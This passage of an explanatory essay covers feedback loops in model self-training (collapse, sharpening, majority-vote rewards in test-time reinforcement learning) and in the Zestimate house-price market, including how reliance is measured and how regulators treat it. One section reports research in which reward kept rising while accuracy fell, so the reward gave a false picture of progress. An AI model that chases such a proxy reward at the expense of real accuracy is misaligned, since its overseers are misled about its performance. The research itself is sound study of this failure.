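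Another remedy is to increase the sample size each round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes self-training as a random walk whose steps get shorter as the samples get larger. If the sample size starts at 100 and doubles every round, the two-answer model loses only about 2% of its uncertainty in total.

Researchers disagree about whether mixing real and synthetic data is enough to prevent model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists despite mixing, and suggests that developers may need new real data every round. Some of the disagreement may be about definitions, since *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts at least four phenomena that researchers have studied under the name "model collapse".

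### Training on the favourite answer

Random samples keep the average where it is, but many developers don't use random samples. They train the model on its top answer, on the majority vote among several answers, or on the answers it is most confident about. Each of these choices favours whichever answer is already ahead. Starting from 60%, and with plenty of labels per round, the probability of A becomes:

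| Labels for the next round | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 60% on average | 60% on average |
| Majority votes of 25 answers each | 85% | over 99.9% |
| The more confident half of the answers | 100% | 100% |
| The top answer | 100% | 100% |

This is sharpening, and it takes one or two rounds, whereas drift takes more than a hundred. The outcome is also less random, because the answer that was most probable at the start nearly always prevails. This is an advantage if that answer is usually right.

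The practice is much older than language models. In pseudo-labelling, which dates from 2013, a classifier labels unlabelled examples and then trains on the labels it is confident about. Researchers have long known that this can make a classifier over-confident, because it keeps training on its own wrong labels as if they were correct.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate the difference between choosing the most likely label and sampling one. In a set of photographs of women in hospitals, two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but the two cannot be told apart from the pictures. A model that chooses the most likely label calls every woman in new photographs a nurse, so it adds no "doctor" labels. A model that samples its labels calls a random two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, which keeps the original proportions.

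They also derive a limit on the damage when people keep adding labels of their own. Suppose people add m labels per round, the model adds k, and a single training adds at most δ to the bias already in the data. The model's bias then never exceeds

δ × (m + k)/m

If people supply one new label in ten, the total is at most ten times δ. If they supply none, there is no limit.

### Why exact samples don't sharpen

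Developers normally adjust a model's weights a little after each batch rather than refitting it from scratch to match its samples. In the two-answer model, these adjustments cancel out on average. Each A in the training data raises the model's score for A by 1 − p, and each B lowers it by p. If p is 0.6, the model produces an A 60% of the time, which raises the score by 0.4, and a B 40% of the time, which lowers it by 0.6. The average change is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

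The same holds for any number of answers. Training on an answer moves the weights in the direction that raises the logarithm of its probability. The average of this direction over exact samples from the model is the gradient of the sum of all the answers' probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero and only random drift remains. If every label is A, every update raises A's probability and no other updates offset the increase.

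### Five rounds on 3,000 questions

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, repeatedly trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on its own answers. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions once, and they fine-tuned it with two passes through those answers. They tested every version on the same 600 multiple-choice questions, which were not in the training set.

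The model hardly lost any knowledge, with its accuracy falling from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the entropy of its answers, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next words, fell by 60% in four rounds.

The original model got 57% of answers right, but its average confidence was already 96%, which left little room for an increase. To measure any change, Sumit and colleagues scaled the original model's confidence down until it matched its accuracy, then applied the same scaling to the later versions. After five rounds, the model's average scaled confidence was 4.9 points above its accuracy. Among the fifth of questions where it was most confident, accuracy had dropped from 87% to 80%.

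Exact samples should not sharpen a model, so the sharpening must have come from the procedure. One cause was the sampler, which, as is common, dropped the least likely words and kept those that made up 95% of the probability. Whenever a single word had 95% or more, the sampler always chose it. This happened at 73% of the steps at the start and 90% after five rounds, so a more confident model also produced less varied labels. The larger cause was training on the answers twice, which pulls the model towards the one answer it happened to give. With exact sampling and a single pass, entropy stayed flat for all five rounds, as the gradient argument predicts, though the researchers ran this version only once.

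| Training method | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (two passes, unlikely words dropped) | 80% | +4.9 points |
| One pass | 94% | −1.7 points |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100% | −7.3 points |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | 88% | −0.3 points |
| More confident half of the answers, two passes | 83% | +4.6 points |
| Half the answers replaced with reference answers | 131% | −19.0 points |

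The version with one pass and exact sampling ended up under-confident by 7.3 points on the multiple-choice test, even though its entropy stayed flat. The zero-gradient argument therefore explains the model's behaviour on its own answers better than its behaviour elsewhere.

The result in the last row is surprising. Mixing in reference answers, which are correct answers from outside the model, is the usual defence against collapse. Here it overcorrected, leaving the model 19 points under-confident with no improvement in its accuracy on the test questions, which was 56.9%. A likely reason is that many reference answers contradicted the model's own. Training on an answer to which the model assigns low probability reduces the probability of its top answer, and repeating this across many questions lowers its confidence overall.

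This change would have helped someone using the original model's raw confidence, which was far too high, but hurt someone who had already corrected that confidence, because the old correction would now be badly wrong. Sumit and colleagues could repair most of the overshoot without any correct answers, by rescaling the confidence each round until its average entropy matched that of the corrected original. This worked because self-training mostly changed the overall level of confidence.

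### When the majority answer earns the reward

Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning, where the model tries several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In test-time reinforcement learning, an answer earns the reward if it agrees with the majority of the model's own answers to that question. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show where this leads. If training fully optimised the reward each round, while a penalty of strength β held the model near its previous version, each round would give

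new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β at 1, an answer's probability rises from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real training moves only part of that distance each round, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, the model still converges on it, whether or not it is right.

He and colleagues found that accuracy at first rose about as fast as with correct labels and then fell, while the reward kept rising throughout. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady progress, much as a housing site's stated error shrinks while its true error grows. Tuning delayed the fall, but even with the most stable settings, accuracy fell after about 1,000 steps.

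*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of majority labels into those caused by chance in the sampled answers and those on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. A larger vote reduces the first kind of error, but it makes the wrong label more likely on the second kind of question. For example, on a question with two possible answers, if the model is right 60% of the time, a vote of 25 answers is right 85% of the time and a vote of 101 answers is right 98% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the same votes are right only 15% and 2% of the time.

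When two answers start close together, chance affects which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, work through such a case, in which luck in the first few votes lets the runner-up win 30% of the time. After those votes, the majority rule keeps widening the gap. They also kept training on 1,792 questions where one answer had already reached a probability of 95%, and no other answer ever overtook it. Questions also affect one another because they share the same network. The initial leader won 83% of the time when the network trained on each question alone, but 68% when it trained on 64 together.

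In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual maths problems and found that the models got worse on 21.6% of them and learned to solve only 0.7%. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, did worst. On one benchmark it got worse on 54% of the problems, but its average score rose from 44% to 52% because it became more consistent on the problems it could already solve.

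### Wrong labels can cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that models can still learn a good deal from majority rewards. Training combines the effects of all the questions in a batch into one change to the weights. With batches of 64 or more, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. So a wrong label matters mainly if many other wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

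Wilson and colleagues found that wrong majority labels did not measurably change the direction of the update in the five models they tested. They compared the update from majority labels with the one from correct labels, using a score that is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposite ones. After allowing for sampling noise, the score was 1 within the margin of error. They then deliberately flipped some of the correct labels. Flipping 20% at random left the score at about 1, but flipping 20% by a single rule based on answer length cut it to 0.29. Flipping about 31% by that rule pushed the model the wrong way.

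House prices behave in the same way, since averaging sales removes separate errors but not shared ones.

Training on other questions can correct a wrong majority answer. In a set of 66 hard problems that the model had not trained on, the majority answer was wrong at first. After 20 training steps it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as expected by chance. Training on correct labels helped more than training on majority labels. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, the share with a correct majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with correct ones.

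Repetition probably explains the difference between this result and the damage that Lin and colleagues saw. They trained on a fixed set of problems, so the same wrong label could influence the model repeatedly, whereas Wilson and colleagues followed short runs on large batches. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when a model keeps returning to the same questions, and in their runs errors were already accumulating slightly faster than chance alone would explain.

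### More verdicts, fewer of them right

A model's confidence can also diverge from its accuracy even when nobody retrains it. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) studied automated research, in which a language model proposes changes to a machine-learning program, tests each one with a full training run and keeps those that help. Before a run, a judge model compares two proposals and predicts which is better. They asked the judge for each verdict twice, swapping the order of the proposals, and counted it only if the two answers agreed.

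Before any changes had been accepted, the judge gave a verdict on 76% of pairs and was right on 82.8% of those. Once the program had three or more successful changes, the judge gave a verdict on 85% of pairs and was right on only 56.9%. Harder choices late in a project might explain some of the drop, but they can't explain all of it. When Ji and Ding showed the judge the results of a few similar past attempts, its accuracy on the late pairs rose to 83.5% and it gave fewer verdicts.

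The judge's weights stayed fixed throughout, so this is not self-training and is not evidence about drift or sharpening. It does suggest that a model can become more likely to commit as its judgement gets worse, and that measured outcomes can correct this.

### How far the parallel with pricing goes

Self-training and the pricing loop share an underlying problem: the labels carry less information from outside the model, so agreement with them becomes a poor measure of accuracy. Pure self-training is like a housing market where people rely fully on the model from the start, because self-generated labels contain none of the human judgement that sale prices still partly reflect.

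But self-training has no buyers and sellers who rely on the model more as its stated error shrinks. Developers set the share of self-generated labels and can change it before the next round, while a housing site can't make buyers forget an estimate. The closest equivalent to buyers' and sellers' growing trust is a sampler or filter that depends on the model's confidence, like the one that dropped unlikely words more often as the model became more confident.

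At full reliance, the pricing model's estimates freeze while house values keep changing. Self-training has the opposite problem, because the model's probabilities change while the right answers usually stay the same. That stability is why keeping the original data works so well for language models. A correct answer to a trivia question from 2020 is usually still correct, but a sale price from 2020 is a poor guide to what the house is worth now, even if no estimate influenced it.

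Many of a language model's answers can also be checked. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to check answers and gives verified ones more weight in the vote, which can overturn a wrong majority answer before training reinforces it. House valuations can't be checked this way, because no tool can look up a house's true value.

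## How to detect the loop and correct the stated error

A housing site can't determine its model's true error from sale prices alone. Suppose the site's estimates typically miss the sale price by $5,400, and people's own valuations are typically off by $10,000. By the stated-error formula, the model could have a true error of about $3,500 with no reliance on it, or a true error of $10,000 with 50% reliance. Collecting more sales wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same gap.

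Watching how estimates change over time doesn't help either, because a model's consecutive predictions are almost always strongly correlated, whether or not one influences the next (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013, *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*). Separating influence from accuracy requires a change in the estimate that is unrelated to the house. A site can arrange this by adding errors to its estimates or hiding some of them, and outsiders can wait for such a change to happen by accident.

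### Adding small random errors

Wager and colleagues give the example of a search engine model that predicts whether a result is news. The model has learned that news gets many clicks. If the search engine features the results that the model rates as news, those results get more clicks, and the model then rates them as even more likely to be news.

They define feedback as the difference between the model's next prediction and the one it would have made if nobody had published its earlier predictions. Turning the model off would show this directly, but in a large system other programs depend on its output. So they publish each prediction with a small random number added, the noise, and check whether the noise turns up in the next round of predictions:

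feedback = covariance(next prediction, noise)/variance(noise)

The covariance measures how much the noise and the next prediction move together. Because the noise is random, it is unrelated to anything about the search result, so it can affect the next prediction only if publishing the current one changed something. If an extra point of noise raises the next prediction by 0.3 points on average, the feedback is 0.3.

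On a housing site, the experiment can measure the reliance α by using the sale price instead of the next prediction. If homes with $8,000 added to their estimates sell for $1,200 more, reliance is 15%. This includes any effect the estimate has through the list price, so the experiment could determine whether the sale-price response to the Zestimate is closer to 0.16, 0.38 or 0.77.

It would take a lot of sales. Wager and colleagues prove that with n predictions the standard error of the result is about

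scatter/(size of the noise × √n)

where the scatter is the natural variation in whatever the noise might affect. In Malik and Manzoor's sample, the standard deviation of sale prices is almost as large as their average. With noise of 2%, measuring reliance to within a standard error of 3 percentage points would then take roughly 2.6 million sales. Wager and colleagues' remedy is to subtract what the current prediction already implies about the next one. A house typically sells within about 10% of its estimate, and using only that remaining scatter cuts the requirement to about 28,000 sales.

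The distribution of the noise also matters. Wager and colleagues suggest flipping a coin for each item and adding or subtracting a fixed amount if the harm depends on the largest error anyone receives. On a housing site, every estimate would be exactly 2% too high or too low. A bell curve with the same spread would give one home in 80 an error above 5%.

Adding separate noise to each home's estimate measures reliance well but can miss the feedback into later estimates. If the model averages twenty sales, each sale counts for only a twentieth of the next estimate. At a reliance of 50%, only 2.5% of one home's noise would carry into that estimate, even though half of any error common to all twenty homes would. To find the loop gain, the site would have to compare the next estimate with the average noise across the group, or give every home in the group the same noise. Using the same noise also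 captures what people pick up from their neighbours' estimates, but it needs many more sales because each group counts as only one trial.

The method also can't measure the effect of publishing an estimate rather than none, because it compares sellers shown slightly higher estimates with sellers shown slightly lower ones. If seeing any estimate made every seller ask 3% more, the difference between the two groups would stay the same. Wager and colleagues acknowledge this and set the average feedback to zero. They can still fit feedback that varies with the size of the prediction, which would be useful in housing if sellers follow high estimates more readily than low ones.

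*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, a 2015 account of the same method, states the method's assumption that only the latest published prediction matters. This assumption may fail in housing, where an owner can remember last year's estimate.

Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 records from a search-engine model. They added artificial feedback to half of them, using rules that violated the method's assumptions, and simulated five rounds with noise. The method recovered the shape of the feedback fairly well. The test shows that the method can detect feedback of a plausible size, but not that the live search engine had any.

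The bigger obstacle in housing is that the errors affect real sales. If the company deliberately subtracts 2% from the estimate of a $400,000 home, the owner loses about $1,200 at a reliance of 15%. Malik and Manzoor note that websites and search engines run such experiments all the time, but think public scrutiny might rule them out for house prices.

### Hiding some estimates

Malik and Manzoor also suggest hiding the estimates of randomly chosen homes. Comparing average sale prices with and without an estimate would reveal nothing about reliance, because errors in their model average zero. The site should instead keep calculating the estimates it doesn't display, and compare how far prices fall from them in the two groups. By the stated-error formula,

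α = 1 − typical gap when displayed/typical gap when hidden

If the typical gap is $5,400 for displayed estimates and $10,800 for hidden ones, reliance is 50%.

Hiding estimates requires far fewer sales than adding noise. At a reliance of 15%, about 400 sales with hidden estimates would give a standard error of 3 points if the gaps followed a bell curve. Real gaps include more extreme misses, so a few thousand sales is more realistic. But the site has to hide each estimate before the owner decides to sell, and it doesn't know which owners will sell. If owners sell once in ten years, the site would have to hide the estimates for 10,000 homes for a year to get 1,000 sales.

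Buyers and sellers may also notice that the estimate is missing, and Malik and Manzoor warn that they may not assume it is missing by chance. Zillow already withholds estimates it considers too uncertain, so a buyer might reasonably suspect that something is odd about the house. If that suspicion lowered the prices of all the hidden houses by about the same amount, the site could see the drop in their average price and correct for it. It would be harder to correct for owners who respond by paying for an appraisal, because the hidden group would then be better informed than everyone else.

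The neighbours' estimates cause a more serious problem, because they stay visible and may contain the same mistake. Suppose reliance is 50% when a home's own estimate is visible, and 20% of the error still reaches the price when it is hidden, because people look at the neighbours' estimates. The typical gap for hidden homes is then $8,600 instead of $10,800. The site would calculate reliance as about 38% and the true error as about $7,600, when they are actually 50% and $10,000. Estimates on rival sites have the same effect if they share the mistake. Hiding the estimates for whole neighbourhoods would reduce the neighbours' influence, but the missing numbers would be even more noticeable.

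### Waiting for an algorithm update

An outsider can't hide or change anyone's estimate, so both teams that studied the Zestimate used Zillow's algorithm updates. The advantage over a deliberate experiment is that Zillow was trying to improve its estimates, and nobody received a wrong number for research.

Researchers can use an update to measure reliance only if the change in the estimate is unrelated to what buyers and sellers know and researchers don't. Malik and Manzoor assume that the algorithm uses no home features that Zillow's pages leave out, and that later sale prices don't affect the recalculated estimates. Fu and colleagues assume that people don't start valuing a feature differently at the same time as Zillow does.

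Researchers also need saved copies of the old pages. According to Fu and colleagues, most earlier studies relied on Zillow's graphs of past estimates, which don't necessarily show the numbers people saw at the time. The company also chooses when to make updates, so researchers can use them to measure reliance in 2019, say, but not now.

Zillow could turn an update into an experiment by releasing the new model for a random half of homes a few months before the rest, then comparing sale prices between the halves wherever the two models disagreed. Malik and Manzoor don't list this option, but it avoids the main objections to theirs, because every home would have an estimate that Zillow had been willing to publish. Half the homes would get the improved model later, but that is less objectionable than giving them deliberately wrong estimates.

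### From the stated error to the true error

Once a site knows α, it can reverse the stated-error formula, which multiplies the true error and the noise in sale prices by (1 − α)². Dividing by that factor and then subtracting the noise gives

true error = stated error/(1 − α)² − δ × private error

In the example at the start of this section, the stated typical error is $5,400, so its variance is about 29.2 million. At a reliance of 50%, dividing by 0.25 gives 116.7 million. The private error is 100 million and δ is 1/6, so the noise is 16.7 million. Subtracting the noise leaves 100 million, so the corrected typical error is the square root of that, $10,000.

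The correction works well at low reliance and badly at high reliance. The next table keeps the model's true typical error at $10,000 and supposes that the site misjudges reliance by 5 percentage points:

| Actual reliance | Stated error | Corrected error if α is 5 points too low | Corrected error if α is 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $9,200 | $9,300 | $10,700 |
| 50% | $5,400 | $8,900 | $11,300 |
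| 90% | $1,100 | $5,900 | $21,200 |

At 90% reliance, the correct factor is 1/0.1², or 100. If the site thinks reliance is 95%, it multiplies by 400, and if it thinks reliance is 85%, by about 44. At full reliance the stated error is zero and no correction is possible. The formula is therefore least useful in high-reliance markets, where the stated error most needs correcting. Hiding some estimates works better there because the site can measure the larger gap directly instead of multiplying up a tiny one.

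For the Zestimate, the main uncertainty is how accurate sellers' own valuations are, rather than how much sellers rely on the estimate. If their valuations are typically off by 5.3%, the margin of error around Malik and Manzoor's 15% estimate of reliance puts the true error behind a published error of 7% at between 7.2% and 9.0%. Uncertainty about sellers' accuracy gives a wider range, from about 5% to 7.9%. Zillow could learn more by asking owners what they think their home is worth before showing them the estimate than by measuring reliance more precisely.

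A single correction for the whole country would also be misleading if reliance varies. By Malik and Manzoor's rough figures, reliance ranges from 10% for expensive homes to 50% for the cheapest. To cover the prices people would pay without an estimate, the displayed range would have to be about 11% wider for expensive homes and twice as wide for the cheapest. Sites should apply the correction only to estimates made before listing, because later estimates are partly based on the list price.

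If a site published the corrected error, people following the weighting rule would rely on the model less, so the site would have to measure α again. Repeating the measurement is inconvenient but not a flaw, because each new correction would start from a lower, safer level of reliance.

### Training on sales without a visible estimate

Correcting the published error doesn't change the estimates. To improve the estimates, Malik and Manzoor suggest training the model only on sales of homes whose estimates the site had hidden. Those sale prices would not contain the model's earlier mistakes, except for any that influenced them through the prices of neighbouring homes. But the site would have fewer sales to train on, and the owners of those homes would not see an estimate.

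Earlier sections used an invented market in which each group has twenty sales, similar houses share their errors and people's valuations are typically off by $30,000. If the site hides the estimates of 10% of homes there, it has only two clean sales per group to average. Putting the smaller samples into Malik and Manzoor's formula gives:

| Share of homes hidden | Typical error with clean labels | Reliance above which clean labels are better |
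|---|---|---|
| 10% | $24,000 | 65% |
| 25% | $23,000 | 46% |
| 50% | $22,700 | 32% |

With ordinary labels, the typical error in this market is $22,500 at a reliance of 15% and $30,400 at 90%. Clean labels therefore give a smaller error only at high reliance, unless the site hides very many estimates. The table also understates the error with clean labels, because it is based on the assumption that two houses represent their group as well as twenty do.

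If reliance is at the level measured for the Zestimate, it makes more sense to train on all the sales and use the homes with hidden estimates only for testing. A nationwide test needs a few thousand sales, while training needs enough for every kind of house in every neighbourhood. Even if the hidden estimates were used only for testing, the owners of those homes would lose some of the benefit that the Pittsburgh study found. Asking for volunteers would be fairer but would bias the comparison, since owners are probably keenest to hide estimates that are too low.

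A site that knows α can also clean its labels by arithmetic. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* mentions correcting for feedback afterwards as an ambitious extension of its method. For house prices, rearranging the price rule gives

price without the estimate = (sale price − α × estimate)/(1 − α)

The house with the damp cellar sold for $406,000 with an estimate of $420,000 and a reliance of 30%. Taking 30% of the estimate from the price leaves $280,000, and dividing by 0.7 gives $400,000, which is its true value. (A real sale would also include noise, which the formula doesn't remove.)

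This method uses every sale and hides nothing, but it has the same weakness as the corrected error. If the site assumes a reliance of 45% when the real figure is 50%, 9% of the estimate's error stays in the label, compared with 50% in an uncorrected label. If the site assumes 95% when the real figure is 90%, it overcorrects, and an estimate $20,000 too high produces a label $20,000 too low.

### Limits that platforms already apply

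Fu and colleagues report that Zillow hides a Zestimate when it conflicts with the list price, and they count this as a safeguard against spreading errors. It probably stops some bad estimates from reaching buyers. But it works only when the seller has ignored the estimate, so it catches fewer bad estimates the more closely sellers follow them. The owner of the damp-cellar house saw an estimate of $420,000 and listed at $425,000, so nothing looked wrong.

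These missing estimates are also a poor substitute for randomly missing ones. They belong to homes where the model and the seller disagree, so the home or the seller is likely to be unusual. A site that used these homes as its clean test set would probably make its model look worse than it is, and leaving them out of its accuracy figures would make the model look better.

### What regulators require

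The United States has a rule on the quality of automated valuation models, but only for mortgage lending. Six federal agencies adopted it in *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024), as the Dodd-Frank Act required. It took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025). The rule covers lenders, and companies that turn mortgages into securities, when they use a model to value someone's main home. They must have controls designed to

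- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protect against the manipulation of data
- seek to avoid conflicts of interest
- test and review random samples
- comply with laws against discrimination.

The agencies let each institution decide how to comply with the rule. Some commenters on the draft wanted the rule to cover valuations of a main home for any purpose, and others wanted it to apply to the companies that build the models. The agencies followed the statute and limited the rule to lenders' and issuers' decisions about credit and securities, so it doesn't cover estimates that a website shows to the public.

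None of the five standards mentions a model's influence on the prices used to test it. Neither random testing nor a fresh test set solves this problem, which can affect even a lender's model that no buyer sees. If that model makes the same mistakes as the Zestimate, and the Zestimate has moved sale prices towards those mistakes, the lender's model will also look more accurate than it is.

American regulators' general advice to banks has the same gap. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, recommends comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes. It warns about models that depend on one another or share the same data, but doesn't cover the possibility that a model might change the outcomes. It is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.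 Malik and Manzoor expect that regulators may eventually have to control pricing models as they control asset-pricing models in finance. Extending this guidance to housing sites would not be enough, because the loop distorts the comparison that the guidance recommends.

Policy is moving towards wider use of valuation models. An executive order of March 2026, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (Federal Register, 2026), told the agencies to consider expanding the use of alternative valuation models and AI valuation tools, and reducing appraisal requirements for low-risk loans. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026) reports that three banking and housing-finance groups responded in August by asking the agencies to exempt home loans below $625,000 from appraisal, up from $400,000. They also asked that lenders be allowed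 to use automated tools as their main check on a property without first asking their regulator. With fewer appraisals, fewer houses would be inspected for problems such as a damp cellar.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops by requiring high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to limit the risk of biased outputs influencing their future inputs. But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not valuing a home, so the requirement probably wouldn't cover a public house-price estimate.
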